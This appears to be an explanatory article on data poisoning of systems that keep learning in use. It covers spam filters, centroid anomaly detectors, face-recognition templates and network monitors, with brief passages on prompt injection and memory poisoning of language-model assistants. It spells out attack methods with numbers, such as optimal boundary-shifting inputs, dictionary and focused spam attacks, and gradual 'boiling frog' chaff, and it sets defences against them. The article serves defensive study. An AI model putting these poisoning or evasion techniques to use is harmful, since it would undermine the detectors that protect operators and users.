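# Data poisoning of online-learning agents: can an agent exposed to malicious input keep treating attacks as threats?

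## What does it take for a learning system to keep recognising threats?

In a data poisoning attack, the attacker supplies inputs, labels or feedback that a machine-learning system will learn from, chosen to change how it behaves later. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US standards agency NIST, traces the first cases to computer security, with attacks on software that generated computer-worm signatures in 2006 and on spam filters in 2008. Both learned from traffic that strangers could send.

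Spam filters, network intrusion detectors and some AI agents keep learning while they are in use. If such a system trains on input that an attacker can send, the attacker has some influence over its training for as long as it runs. The central question is whether the system can keep treating attacks as threats, or whether enough malicious input will eventually teach it that they are harmless.

### A mail filter that updates every night

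A company might use a filter to sort incoming messages into legitimate mail and spam. The filter splits each message into words, scores each word by how often it has appeared in past spam and legitimate mail, and combines the scores into one number. Messages above a threshold go to the spam folder. The line between what the filter accepts and what it flags is its decision boundary. Every night the filter updates its word scores to include the day's mail, which moves the boundary a little.

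Online learning means updating a model after each new input or small batch, while the model is in use. Kloft and Laskov (2010), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, study the extreme case, in which the model changes after every data point. Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2006), in *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?*, observed that this continual change gives an adversary a chance to shape what the model learns, and that gradual attacks of this sort may be hard to detect. A survey cited in *Online AutoML* (2026), a study of poisoning in networks of connected devices, found that systems that learn from live streams are particularly vulnerable because they lack an offline checkpoint where someone could validate the data.

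Training the filter once and freezing it would let the company avoid all this, but the filter could not adapt to concept drift, which is honest change over time in what normal or harmful inputs look like. For example, the company may open an office abroad and start to receive invoices in a new language. Spam changes faster. *The War Against Spam* (Taylor, Fingal and Aberdeen, 2007), an account of Gmail's defences, reported that the source and content of a dedicated campaign can change hourly, and concluded that effective learning methods must be online and adapt to few examples. Drift can be abrupt or gradual, a distinction that *Streaming Continual Learning for Unified Adaptive Intelligence in Dynamic Environments* (2026) draws for data streams in general. Gradual drift is harder for a defender to handle because a patient attacker can produce something that resembles it.

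Continual learning, a related but separate idea, means training one model on a sequence of tasks or data sets while trying to keep what it learned earlier. Suppose the company's engineers train the filter on advertising spam in January, on phishing (messages that pose as a bank or a colleague to obtain passwords) in April, and on infected attachments in July. By July the filter may have become worse at recognising advertising spam, even though no one attacked it. Researchers call this loss catastrophic forgetting, and *A Practical Guide to Streaming Continual Learning* (2026) notes that it is worse on streams where new concepts suddenly replace old ones. A filter can therefore become worse at recognising a threat if it trains on misleading examples or goes too long without seeing examples of that threat.

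### Poisoning, evasion and prompt injection

A spammer who misspells a telltale word to get past a filter is using evasion, which disguises one attack so that the current model misses it but leaves the model unchanged. Poisoning changes the model, so that a message it would have caught on Monday gets through on Friday without disguise. The practical test is to run the same message through the Monday and Friday versions of the model.

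Prompt injection arises when the company replaces the filter with an assistant built on a large language model. A message may then contain hidden instructions to do something the user did not ask for, such as forwarding the message as urgent. Vassilev and colleagues list this as a separate class of attack on generative AI. The instructions work through the text the model is currently reading and need not change anything it has learned. Prompt injection and data poisoning overlap when the assistant saves something from the message and consults it later.

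Barreno and colleagues proposed the standard taxonomy of attacks on learning systems in 2006, with three axes. Influence separates causative attacks, which alter training, from exploratory ones, which do not; poisoning is causative and evasion is exploratory. Security violation separates integrity attacks from availability attacks. Specificity ranges from targeted attacks, aimed at one message or a small set, to indiscriminate ones, which succeed with any error of the right kind. *The security of machine learning* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2010) illustrates the first two axes with four attacks on a mail filter.

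| | Integrity: spam gets through | Availability: legitimate mail is lost or buried |
|---|---|---|
| Causative | A spammer sends harmless messages built from the words of a planned campaign. The filter trains on them and later passes the campaign. | An attacker sends spam padded with ordinary words. The filter trains on it and later blocks ordinary mail. |
| Exploratory | A spammer obscures or replaces telltale words until a message passes. | An attacker sends spam that carries the victim's address as its sender. Bounces and angry replies flood the victim's inbox. |

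In the 2006 paper, "availability" covered any attack that caused so many errors, of both kinds, that the system became useless. By the 2010 paper, it usually meant false alarms. The wider sense is more useful for a system that has to stay in service, since a filter that errs at random is as unusable as one that blocks everything. A backdoor is a learned fault that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. It is an integrity attack, but it requires more from the attacker, who must plant the trigger in the training data and include it in the later attack.

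### Why exposure does not by itself teach harmlessness

A filter changes only through its update rule, the procedure that combines the old model, the new input and some signal about that input to produce the next model. Depending on the signal, the same thousand phishing messages can make one system better at detecting phishing and another worse. In adversarial training, a standard defence against evasion, engineers generate attacks during training and add them with their correct labels. Vassilev and colleagues report that training on stronger attacks produces a more resilient model, though usually one that is less accurate on clean data. Five common update rules differ in what would have to go wrong for a system to stop recognising threats.

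An anomaly detector learns what is normal from unlabelled traffic and flags whatever deviates. It comes to treat inputs as normal if they are frequent or resemble what it has already accepted. *WAPP* (2026) studies a web firewall that learns from live traffic which requests to permit, so malicious requests accepted into the learning data can end up on the permitted list. If, as a precaution, the model retrains only on inputs it classified as normal, blatant attacks have no effect on it, however many arrive. But inputs just inside the boundary can still shift the model step by step towards accepting an attack, as happens with a detector that measures distance from the average of past inputs.

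A supervised model learns from labelled examples. A phishing message labelled as spam moves the model's boundary so that it catches more like it. To make many filters catch fewer, an attacker needs wrong labels, but some can be misled with correct ones because a label applies to the whole message and the model learns from its features. The causative integrity attack in the table uses harmless messages with correct labels. It works on a filter that counts single words, because a sales pitch and an innocent sentence made of the same words look identical to it. Barreno and colleagues also describe a 2006 attack by Newsome and others on Polygraph, a program that learned signatures of changing computer viruses. The attacker put the same irrelevant feature into every malicious sample, and every sample was correctly labelled. Polygraph treated the feature as a necessary part of the attack, so it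 missed later attacks without it.

Correct labels can do damage in the direction of false alarms too. Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, assumed that every poisoned message enters training as spam, which it is. Their target, the open-source filter SpamBayes, starts from a raw score for each word:

score = s / (s + h)

Here s is the share of spam messages that contain the word, and h is the share of legitimate messages that do. In a training set of 5,000 spam and 5,000 legitimate messages, a word that occurs in 20 legitimate messages and no spam has a raw score of 0. Adding 100 spam messages that contain the word, just under 1% of the new total, raises s to about 0.020 and leaves h at 0.004, so the score rises to 0.83. The filter now treats an innocent word as a sign of spam, even though the added messages were accurately labelled.

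A model trained on its own guesses uses its past decisions as labels, so it reinforces whatever it got right or wrong at the start. Gmail's designers met this problem even without poisoning, because users report mistakes and the system must infer labels for the messages they don't report. Taylor and colleagues considered a new form of spam that fewer than half of its recipients report. Unless the engineers sample carefully, most of those messages can enter training as legitimate mail. If the filter catches the first wave, the same loop helps the defender instead. An attacker therefore gains a great deal by getting the first few messages past the filter.

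A reward learner adjusts its behaviour to earn more of some feedback signal. If a company rewards its email filter whenever no one complains, the filter earns the same reward for delivering a phishing message that fools its recipient as for delivering a genuine one. The effect of the feedback therefore depends on who supplies it and what they can observe. The clearest field evidence on corrupted feedback comes from ordinary classifiers, which use user reports as labels. In *Attacks against machine learning*, Bursztein (2018) counted at least four large attempts between late November 2017 and early 2018 in which spammers tried to skew Gmail's filter by reporting huge numbers of spam messages as "not spam". He also described people falsely reporting legitimate content to harm a competitor or take revenge. These cases don't prove how a reward-trained system would respond, but such a system depends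 on the same kind of feedback channel.

An agent with memory may learn without changing its model. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) defines such an agent as a system in which a language model plans, uses tools, acts on an environment and adapts to the results. Its memory keeps information between steps and across sessions, in forms ranging from a record of the conversation to a searchable store. An assistant that reads a phishing message becomes safer if it stores a note that the sender is fraudulent, but less safe if it stores the message's own claim that the sender is a trusted supplier. Memory poisoning exploits the second possibility.

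Real systems mix these rules. In 2007, Gmail computed the reputation of senders from both its filter's own classifications and user reports. To judge the reliability of any such system, it helps to know which signal drives its updates and who can influence that signal; the number of attacks it has met is a poor guide.

### The two-part retention requirement

To say that a system "keeps recognising threats" is too loose to test. An exact requirement needs a stated class of attacks, for instance phishing messages that ask for a password, and two limits, m for misses and a for false alarms. At every time t while the system is in use:

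- the miss rate, the share of attacks in the stated class that the current model lets through, is at most m;
- the false-alarm rate, the share of legitimate inputs at that time that the current model flags, is at most a.

Threat recognition is one minus the miss rate. The words "at every time" matter because an attacker can choose when to strike. A filter that performs well on average over a year but fails for one day has failed if the campaign arrives that day, and in the causative integrity attack above, the spammer waits for such a day. Kloft and Laskov argue that security concerns what may happen, so experiments on average behaviour cannot establish that a system is secure.

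A filter can easily meet either limit alone, by flagging every message to avoid misses or accepting every message to avoid false alarms. A filter that flags a random fraction p of all mail, without reading any of it, has a miss rate of 1 − p and a false-alarm rate of p, which always add up to 1. A filter therefore needs some ability to recognise attacks to meet both limits only if m + a is less than 1. In practice, both m and a have to be much lower. At a company that receives 10,000 legitimate messages a day, a filter with a false-alarm rate of 1% wrongly flags 100 of them.

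Experiments on the SpamBayes filter show that the miss rate alone can be misleading. Barreno and colleagues trained the filter on inboxes of about 1,000 messages, half of them spam. Without an attack, it labelled 80% of spam as spam and 18% as "unsure", and it recognised 97% of legitimate mail. The researchers then contaminated 1% of the training set with an idealised attack whose messages contain every possible word. The filter's miss rate improved, since it now labelled 100% of spam as spam. But it also labelled 83% of legitimate messages as spam and 12% as unsure, and correctly accepted fewer than one in twenty. The researchers considered even a 10% false-alarm rate enough to make a spam filter unusable. A user who switches the filter off receives all the spam, so exceeding the false-alarm limit can lead to exceeding the miss limit as well.

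Freezing the model has drawbacks too. On a fixed class of attacks, a frozen filter keeps the miss rate it had when training ended. But it may miss new variants of an attack, and its false alarms can rise as legitimate mail drifts away from the mail it learned from. In 2006, Barreno and colleagues described the underlying tradeoff, in which a learner that relies more on prior knowledge and less on data is harder to manipulate but less able to adapt.

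The choice of attack class also matters. If the class includes every disguise a spammer might invent, the filter can fail the requirement through evasion alone, without any poisoning. A filter can also meet the requirement and still be useless if the class includes only last year's messages.

### What a threat model must fix

No learning system can guarantee a limit on its misses or false alarms against an attacker with unlimited power. Barreno and colleagues remark that if an attacker has arbitrary control over all of the training data, it is difficult to see how a learner could learn anything useful. A claim of reliability therefore means little without a threat model, which states what the attacker wants and can do.

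The first number specified is usually the fraction of the learning data that the attacker controls, which *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning* (2025) calls the poisoning budget. The unit used to measure this fraction matters. Nelson and colleagues found that 204 attack messages, 2% of a training set of 10,000, could contain about 6.4 times as many words as all of the original mail. A limit on words would have stopped an attack that a limit on messages would have let through. For systems that learn over long periods, timing matters as well, and *Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2026) considers how many tasks the attacker can poison, how large each disturbance may be, and whether it shifts the data in a consistent direction or only makes them noisier.

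The attacker's knowledge ranges from full access to the model and its training data (a white-box attack) to the ability to submit inputs and observe results (a black-box attack). Security engineers generally assume that the attacker knows the algorithm, because a defence should not depend on a secret design. Kloft and Laskov also assume that the attacker knows the trained model at every moment, since someone who can intercept the same traffic can train a close copy. This adaptive attacker chooses each poisoned input based on what the model has learned so far. The assumption is strong, but spammers do regularly test whether their messages arrive.

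Permitted inputs are the restrictions on what the attacker can send. In the SpamBayes experiments, the attacker could write any message body but had little control over the headers and could not choose the label. Vassilev and colleagues call attacks without control over labels clean-label poisoning. Some threat models also require the attack to avoid detection, for example by limiting the false alarms it may cause before an operator would notice and intervene.

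Finally, an attacker who can only add data is much weaker than one who can change existing data. Kloft and Laskov compare this to "append" and "write" permission on a file. Anyone can add to the company's mail by sending a message, but changing last month's training set requires a break-in. For the nightly filter, a usable threat model might assume that the attacker controls 1% of each day's messages and 1% of its words, fully knows the algorithm, has an account for testing messages, and can write anything in the message body, but cannot influence labels or change stored mail. If the attacker can also click "not spam" from a thousand hijacked accounts, they can influence labels, and any assurance given under that model no longer applies.

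## How can accepted inputs move a detector until an attack looks normal?

Researchers have calculated how far an attacker can move the boundary of one simple anomaly detector, and how many inputs that takes. The detector learns only from inputs it has accepted. It converts each input into a list of numbers, which represents a point in space, and keeps the mean of the points it has learned from, called the centroid. It flags any input farther than a fixed distance r from the centroid, so the region it accepts is a ball of radius r.

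In *Attacking a Hypersphere Learner*, Joseph, Nelson and colleagues (2019) trace the problem to the design of virus and intrusion detectors. They credit the first analysis to Nelson in 2005 and Nelson and Joseph in 2006. Kloft and Laskov extended that analysis to detectors that forget old data and to attackers who control only part of the traffic. The hypersphere method is crude, but several intrusion detection systems have used it, partly because it needs little computation.

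In their model, the detector starts from n clean inputs. If a new input falls inside the ball, the detector averages it into the centroid; otherwise it flags and discards it. The radius stays fixed. Operators usually set it by hand after inspecting false alarms, and a radius learned from data would give the attacker something else to poison. The attacker wants the detector to accept one malicious input, the target, which lies outside the ball. The attacker always knows where the centroid is and can add inputs but not alter stored ones.

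### The best attack, one input at a time

The attacker's next input has to lie inside the ball, or the detector will discard it. Kloft and Laskov proved that the input that moves the centroid furthest towards the target in a single step lies where a straight line from the centroid to the target crosses the ball's edge. Once the detector has learned from that input, the ball sits slightly closer to the target, and the attacker places the next input at the new crossing point. The detector accepts every one of these inputs, so none of them raises an alarm.

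The displacement D is the distance the centroid has moved towards the target, divided by the ball's radius r. A target three radii from the original centroid is two radii outside the ball, so the attacker needs D = 2 for the ball to reach it.

Suppose first that the attacker sends all the new data and the detector keeps everything. When the k-th poisoned input arrives, it becomes one of n + k points in the average. It lies exactly one radius ahead of the old centroid, so it moves the centroid by 1/(n + k) of a radius. After i poisoned inputs, the total is

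D = 1/(n + 1) + 1/(n + 2) + … + 1/(n + i) ≤ ln(1 + i/n)

where ln is the natural logarithm. The inequality holds because the sum is smaller than the area under the curve 1/x between n and n + i. Solving for i gives the attacker's minimum effort:

i ≥ n(e^D − 1)

The number of inputs an attacker needs grows exponentially with the distance the detector has to be moved, because every input the attacker sends adds to the data that later inputs have to shift.

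Now suppose the detector's memory has a constant size n. In the version that is easiest to analyse, each new input x changes the centroid c to c + (x − c)/n. A poisoned input at the edge then moves the centroid by 1/n of a radius, however many came before it, and the total is simply

D = i/n

With n = 1,000, the two detectors compare as follows.

| Displacement needed, in radii | Poisoned inputs if the detector keeps everything | Poisoned inputs with a fixed memory |
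|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 105 | 100 |
| 1 | 1,718 | 1,000 |
| 2 | 6,389 | 2,000 |
| 3 | 19,086 | 3,000 |
| 5 | 147,413 | 5,000 |

Updating in batches limits how fast an attacker can move the detector. If the detector keeps all the data it has accepted but retrains only once a night, every input it accepts during the day lies within one radius of the same centroid. The average of those inputs does too, so the centroid moves by less than one radius a night, no matter how many inputs the attacker sends.

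### What forgetting costs

A detector that keeps every input resists poisoning because it becomes harder to move as it ages, but this also makes it slow to follow honest change. *Online Anomaly Detection under Adversarial Impact* (Kloft and Laskov, 2010) calls unlimited memory unrealistic for this reason. If honest traffic settles around a new average, still inside the ball, after the detector has stored a million inputs, the centroid needs another million honest inputs to cover half the distance. A detector with a fixed memory of 1,000 inputs needs about 693. An attacker who wants to move the centroid by two radii needs about 6.4 million inputs against the first detector and 2,000 against the second. A larger fixed memory slows both the attacker and the adaptation to honest change in proportion to its size.

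Experiments on face recognition show a similar weakness. Many devices add new images to the stored template of a user's face to keep up with changes in age, beards and lighting. *Poisoning Adaptive Biometric Systems* applied the two update rules above to such templates. *Biometric Backdoors* (Lovisotto, Eberz and Martinovic, 2019) later simulated an attacker who wears patterned glasses that make a series of photos look enough like the victim to enter the template. The attack succeeds once the system accepts more than half of the attacker's photos without the glasses. The researchers tested 1,000 attacker-victim pairs on a centroid detector that started with ten genuine images. When all stored images counted equally, three poisoned images were enough for the attack to succeed in 9 to 20% of pairs, depending on the neural network that processed the images. When recent images counted for more,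 three were enough in 55 to 86% of pairs.

A detector with a fixed memory also needs a rule for deleting stored inputs, and Kloft and Laskov found no safe one. Deleting an input at random gives the attacker the same average shift of i/n. Deleting the oldest makes the attack faster, because the first 1,000 points deleted are honest ones from around the original centroid, and each is replaced by a point much farther in the attacker's direction. A shift of two radii then takes only about 1,160 inputs.

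In a simulation by Kloft and Laskov, an attacker could still move the centroid at a steady rate when the detector deleted the stored point most similar to each new one. This rule looks more promising because an attacker who sends many similar inputs should mostly replace their own. The simulation used 500 poisoned inputs against a memory of 100 points, and calculated at each step which stored point the attacker should displace and where to place the new input. With two-dimensional data, the attack made about as much progress as against a detector that keeps everything. With 100 dimensions, it moved the centroid faster than against the simple fixed-memory rule, because in high dimensions an input can lie far from even its nearest neighbour. Data from real network traffic usually have many dimensions.

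### An attacker with a limited share

Few attackers can replace all of a system's traffic. Suppose each new input is malicious with probability ν, the attacker's share, and otherwise comes from honest traffic whose average stays at the original centroid. The detector has a fixed memory of n and, for now, accepts every honest input. A malicious input pushes the centroid forward by 1/n of a radius. An honest input pulls it back, on average, by D/n, so the pull grows stronger as the centroid moves away. The expected change per input is

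(ν − (1 − ν)D) / n

Progress stops when the two forces balance, at

D = ν/(1 − ν)

This ratio is the number of malicious inputs per honest input. An attacker with a 20% share sends one malicious input for every four honest ones, so the centroid settles a quarter of a radius from where it began. The ball then reaches 1.25 radii from the original centroid in the target's direction. The centroid's expected position never moves farther than a quarter of a radius, however long the attack lasts, so targets beyond 1.25 radii stay outside the ball on average. The limit on the centroid's movement is 0.05 radii for a 5% share, one radius for 50% and four for 80%.

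The size of the memory affects only how long the centroid takes to approach the limit, not the limit itself. With n = 1,000 and a 20% malicious share, the centroid moves 90% of the possible distance in about 2,900 inputs, roughly 580 of them malicious. Against an attacker with little traffic, this limit is a much stronger guarantee than the exponential one, under which an attack needs many inputs but is never impossible.

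However, this limit applies to the average position, and an attacker needs to succeed only once. Kloft and Laskov also bounded the random variation around the average, which shrinks as the memory grows. In the example with n = 1,000, the standard deviation eventually stays below about 0.03 radii. A target slightly beyond 1.25 radii is still not safe, because a patient attacker can wait for random variation to move the detector far enough.

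### Twenty exploits against real web traffic

The protection this gives depends on how far real attacks lie from normal traffic. Kloft and Laskov recorded 145,069 web requests over ten days at a German research institute and drew 2,950 at random as normal data. Their attacks were 69 instances of 20 exploits from Metasploit, a toolkit security testers use to check systems for known weaknesses. They represented each request by its three-byte sequences and set the radius so that the detector flagged 0.1% of normal requests.

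The researchers first gave the attacker control of all new data. The detector stored 250 requests and deleted the one most similar to each new arrival. All 20 exploits got through after the attacker had sent roughly 5 to 88 requests, or 2% to 35% of the number stored. The centroid moved about half as fast as the simple formula i/n predicts. The researchers attributed this to having to approximate the ideal poisoned point, which may not correspond to any request a computer could send. They built near matches from pieces of normal requests, which can make the poisoned requests unusually long and therefore conspicuous.

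For attackers who control a limited share of traffic, Kloft and Laskov measured how far each exploit lay beyond the edge of the ball and calculated the share needed to reach it. The distances ranged from 0.058 to 0.179 radii, and the shares needed ranged from 5.5% to 15.2%, which they summarise as 5 to 20% of traffic. They then checked the calculation by simulating attacks with the nearest and the farthest exploit. The attack with the nearest, predicted to need 5.5%, succeeded with a 6% share and failed with 4.5%. The attack with the farthest, predicted to need 15.2%, succeeded with 16% and failed with 14%.

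The formula therefore predicted the outcomes well, but the distances are worrying because all 20 exploits were less than a fifth of a radius outside the ball. When a detector keeps every input, the number of poisoned inputs an attacker needs grows exponentially with distance, but this adds little protection over such short distances. With 1,000 stored inputs, the farthest exploit takes about 196 poisoned inputs against that detector and 179 against one with a fixed memory. A smaller radius would leave the exploits farther away relative to the radius, but the detector would flag more legitimate requests.

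How hard it is to obtain a 15% share depends on the site. Kloft and Laskov argue that the cost would be exorbitant on a highly visible site. But on a server that receives 10,000 legitimate requests a day, the attacker would need to add about 1,800, which a single computer can easily send.

### Stopping the updates when false alarms rise

The limit of ν/(1 − ν) relies on the detector accepting every honest input. As the ball moves towards the target, honest inputs on the opposite side begin to fall outside it. The detector flags and discards them, so they no longer pull the centroid back, and a larger share of the inputs the detector learns from comes from the attacker. The centroid then moves faster, and more honest inputs fall outside the ball.

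Kloft and Laskov's remedy is a brake based on false alarms. The operator measures the share of honest inputs that the detector flags. If this exceeds a limit α, the system treats the update as an attack and returns to an earlier safe state. With the brake in place, they proved that

expected D ≤ (ν + α(1 − ν)) / ((1 − ν)(1 − α))

For an attacker with a 20% share, the limit is 0.256 radii if α is 0.5% and 0.316 if α is 5%, compared with 0.25 in the idealised case. The brake therefore keeps the limit close to the idealised value but does not lower it. An attacker with a large enough share can still reach a nearby target without causing many false alarms.

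α must be high enough that ordinary fluctuations don't keep stopping the updates, but low enough that the attack doesn't pass unnoticed. Kloft and Laskov ran attacks of 10,000 inputs, varying the share that came from the attacker, and checked the false-alarm rate on 500 honest requests they had set aside. They judged an α of 0.5% workable, which is five times the starting false-alarm rate. They suggest that an operator could collect a day's traffic, estimate the false-alarm rate, and only then let the detector learn from that traffic. This would suit a system that updates every night.

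If the attacker's inputs get into the sample of honest inputs used to measure the false-alarm rate, the detector will accept them and the measured rate will be too low. The proof also assumes that honest inputs spread symmetrically around the centroid along the line to the target, so that a reset does not itself help the attacker. Kloft and Laskov acknowledge that this assumption can fail for some data representations, although their bounds still closely matched the web traffic. An attacker who prefers disruption may also set off the brake on purpose to stop the detector from adapting.

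### Where the assumptions give way

The share ν has to hold at all times, not just as a daily average. Suppose an attacker sends 20% of a day's traffic but concentrates it overnight, so that it makes up 80% of 1,000 consecutive inputs. A detector with a memory of 1,000 can then be expected to move about 0.73 radii by morning, almost three times the limit for a steady 20%.

The model also has only one attacker. If two attackers each send 10% of the traffic and pursue the same target, their combined 20% share can move the centroid by 0.25 radii, compared with 0.11 for either alone. Even if their targets lie at right angles to each other, each can move it 0.125 radii toward its own target, because the other's traffic reduces the honest share that pulls the centroid back. Attackers hinder each other only when their targets are opposed. A defender who relies on the limit should therefore include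 every attacker's traffic in ν.

Honest traffic drifts, although the model assumes its average is fixed. If that average moves 0.3 radii towards the target, an attacker with a 20% share can bring the centroid to 0.55, and the ball then reaches 1.55 radii from its original centre. The detector cannot separate the honest drift from the attacker's influence. *Q-TRACE* (2026), a system for detecting attacks on quantum key distribution (a way of sharing encryption keys through light signals), deals with a similar problem by making two comparisons. The first compares recent measurements with the 48 time windows before them, which largely cancels slow honest drift but can miss an attack that builds up over a longer period. The second uses a fixed record from when the equipment entered service. It eventually catches the slow attack, but honest drift also accumulates in this comparison and makes it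 less sensitive.

The calculation also assumes that the initial data are clean. *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems* (2026) points out that studies of online poisoning do not fully describe contamination of the normal data that engineers collect before deploying a detector. If some of the original n inputs came from the attacker, the detector may already be part of the way toward the attack before the first update.

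Kloft and Laskov's attacker knows the model exactly, which makes the limits conservative. The face recognition experiments suggest how much that knowledge helps. The attackers there had one photo of the victim and never saw the stored template. When they knew the neural network that turns photos into points, ten poisoned images were enough for 77 to 97% of the pairs, against a centroid detector that kept all its data. When they had to design the glasses on a different network, the success rate fell to between 5 and 23%. Most of the failures occurred because the system never accepted the disguised photos. The system accepted some photos but the attack still failed within ten images in only 2% of pairs. Not knowing the network therefore made it harder to get photos accepted, but gave little protection once the system had accepted some.

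One detector in the same study measured the distance to the closest stored image instead of to the average of the stored images (the centroid). A single poisoned image subverted it for 38 to 61% of the pairs, compared with 1 to 4% for the centroid detector, because one accepted image extends the boundary at once without having to shift the average. The centroid formulas do not apply to such detectors, and other learners need their own guarantees.

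A check on false alarms would have done little in these experiments, because the template still held all the genuine user's images and the system accepted the user almost as often as before. A phone also has no separate set of verified photos for measuring false alarms. In earlier work by Biggio and others, which used smaller templates that discarded old images, the system rejected the genuine user more than 40% of the time after five poisoned images. Discarding old images can therefore make an attack easier to notice as well as faster.

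Lovisotto and colleagues proposed checking the direction of updates instead. Honest photos tend to differ from the average in many directions, while poisoned ones consistently differ from it in the direction of the attacker. This check caught over 99% of attacks by the second poisoned image, when the system still accepted fewer than 6% of the attacker's own photos. But honest changes can have a consistent direction too. With the threshold set so that the check missed attacks and flagged honest updates at the same rate, that rate was between 5 and 8% for the three networks over all the honest changes tested, and as high as 14% when the user had put on glasses or sunglasses. The attackers in these tests had not adapted to the check, so the results do not show how well it would work against an attacker who deliberately varied the direction of each step.

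## How have learning detectors fared against attackers?

Between 2008 and 2022, researchers poisoned three kinds of detector that are closer to working products than the centroid model: a spam filter, a traffic monitor for a research network, and neural networks that monitor industrial plants. The attacks usually succeeded. Attackers had to supply anywhere from 1% of a mailbox to several times the original training set, and fairly simple changes to a detector often increased the amount of data they needed.

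### One hundred messages against a spam filter

In 2004 the programmer John Graham-Cumming used one learning spam filter to find words that would get spam past another, which is evasion rather than poisoning. Nelson and colleagues attacked the training itself in 2008. They assumed that an organisation retrains the SpamBayes filter periodically, such as weekly, on all the mail its staff receive.

Their "dictionary attack" is a practical version of the idealised message that contains every possible word. The attacker sends spam containing either the 98,568 words of an English dictionary or the 90,000 most common words on Usenet, an old network of discussion groups. The test mailbox held 10,000 messages, half of them spam, from a public collection based on the energy company Enron's email. After the filter trained on 101 attack messages with the Usenet list, about 1% of the total, it misclassified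 36% of legitimate mail. The English dictionary did less damage because it lacks the slang and misspellings of real mail.

A "focused attack" targets a single message that the victim has not yet received. A contractor who wants a customer's filter to block a rival's bid might send the customer spam that mentions the rival's name, products and employees. Nelson and colleagues simulated this with 20 target messages and a mailbox of 5,000. When the attacker sent 300 messages and guessed 30% of the words in the target, the filter changed its classification of 60% of the targets. With 100 messages and half the words, it misclassified 32%. Partial guesses work because training sharply raises the spam scores of the guessed words and only slightly lowers those of the others.

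Both attacks cause false alarms. The researchers noted that an attacker whose messages entered training as legitimate mail could do more damage by getting spam into the inbox. Their figures therefore apply to a fairly restricted attacker, whose messages enter training only as spam.

One of the two defences they tested, Reject On Negative Impact (RONI), measures how each message would affect the filter before adding it to the training data. The system trains one small filter on 20 messages and another on the same 20 plus the candidate, then compares them on 50 other messages. It does this with five random samples. Adding a dictionary message reduced the number of legitimate messages the filter accepted by at least 6.8 on average, while adding ordinary spam reduced it by at most 4.4. A cut-off between these values caught every dictionary message in the test and rejected none of the 120 ordinary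 spam messages.

RONI could not distinguish focused attacks from ordinary spam. A focused attack affects how a future message is classified, and the mail used for testing may contain nothing like that message. Any check that judges an update by its effect on past data has the same problem.

The other defence moved the thresholds and left the poisoned scores unchanged. If an attack raises the scores of all mail, spam may still score higher than legitimate mail, so a new threshold could separate them. The filter then never labelled legitimate mail as spam, but it labelled almost all spam as "unsure", even when the attacker supplied only 1% of the mailbox, so users would have had to sort it themselves.

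### The boiling frog

The next detector to be attacked looked for denial-of-service attacks on Abilene, a backbone network that linked American research institutions. In a denial-of-service attack, someone sends a victim so much traffic that legitimate users cannot get through. This flood is hard to detect on a backbone because it may be small compared with the other traffic on the link.

The detector measured the traffic on 54 links every five minutes. Most variation in normal traffic follows a few shared patterns, such as the difference between day and night. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the patterns that account for the most variance, and the detector kept the top four. It then split each new measurement y into two parts:

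y = y_normal + y_residual

y_normal is the part the four patterns account for, and y_residual is the remainder. The detector raised an alarm when the squared length of y_residual exceeded a threshold. It retrained every week on the previous week's traffic, excluding anything it had flagged.

An attacker who plans to flood one route can exploit this by first sending varying amounts of useless traffic, or chaff, along it. If the amounts vary enough, one of PCA's patterns rotates towards that route. Much of a later flood then counts as normal variation, so the remainder stays small.

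*Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2008) described how well this worked, and *ANTIDOTE* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2009) extended the tests. The attacker could add traffic, called chaff, but could not delay or delete anyone else's. A locally informed attacker knew the current traffic on the link where the chaff entered, and added the most when that link was busy. A globally informed attacker knew the traffic on every link, including future traffic, which the researchers considered unrealistic but useful as a limit. After one week of poisoning, the researchers simulated a flood on each of 144 routes in each five-minute interval of the following week, for a total of about 290,000 cases.

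| Attacker's knowledge | Average extra traffic on the poisoned links | Floods missed |
|---|---|---|
| No poisoning | 0% | 4% |
| Local | 4% | about 8% |
| Local | 10% | 24% |
| Global | 10% | 38% |
| Global | 30% | over 90% |

Local knowledge was enough to do serious damage. A threat model should account for what the attacker knows as well as the attacker's share of the traffic, because with chaff held at 10% extra traffic, better information raised the share of missed floods from 24% to 38%.

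A sudden 30% rise in traffic might attract attention, so the researchers also tried increasing the chaff slowly over several weeks. They named this schedule after the folktale about boiling a frog by heating the water gradually. Each week's detector accepted some of the chaff, which made the next detector more tolerant and allowed the attacker to add more. With traffic growing by 5% a week, the attacker had a 50% chance of evading detection after three weeks. *Behavior of Machine Learning Algorithms in Adversarial Environments* (Nelson, 2010) compared schedules in which the poisoning grew by between 1% a week, which doubles it in 70 weeks, and 15% a week, which doubles it in five. The 5% and 15% schedules made the detector miss many more floods within a few weeks. The slower schedules took many weeks to do the same damage but were harder to notice.

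The boiling-frog experiments used simulated traffic with a stable weekly pattern. The researchers simulated it because their six months of real traffic changed so much that the PCA detector did not work consistently from week to week, even without an attacker. They argued that a detector that fails under such easy conditions has a serious flaw. But stable traffic also makes an attack easier to plan. On the real network, ordinary changes in traffic might have hidden the chaff or undone its effect, and we can't tell which from the experiment.

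The ANTIDOTE defence replaces variance with the median absolute deviation, which extreme values affect much less. This is the median of the readings' distances from their own median. For example, the traffic readings 10, 11, 12, 13 and 14 have a standard deviation of about 1.6 and a median absolute deviation of 1. If an attacker changes the last reading to 100, the standard deviation rises to about 40, but the median absolute deviation is still 1. ANTIDOTE looks for patterns that are large by this measure and sets its alarm threshold with similar statistics.

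Nelson found that when locally informed attackers added 10% chaff, ANTIDOTE's trade-off between missed floods and false alarms worsened only slightly, while the original detector's became much worse. The two performed similarly on clean data. But the attackers had designed their chaff to raise variance, exploiting a weakness that ANTIDOTE removes. An attacker who designed chaff against the median might do better.

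### Can attackers boil the frog in a water plant?

Kravchik and Shabtai (2020), in *Can't Boil This Frog*, reported much better results for the defender. They studied autoencoders, neural networks that compress their input and then try to reconstruct it. An autoencoder trained on normal sensor readings makes larger errors when reconstructing unusual ones, so a large error triggers an alarm. Operators retrain these detectors because the physical process gradually changes.

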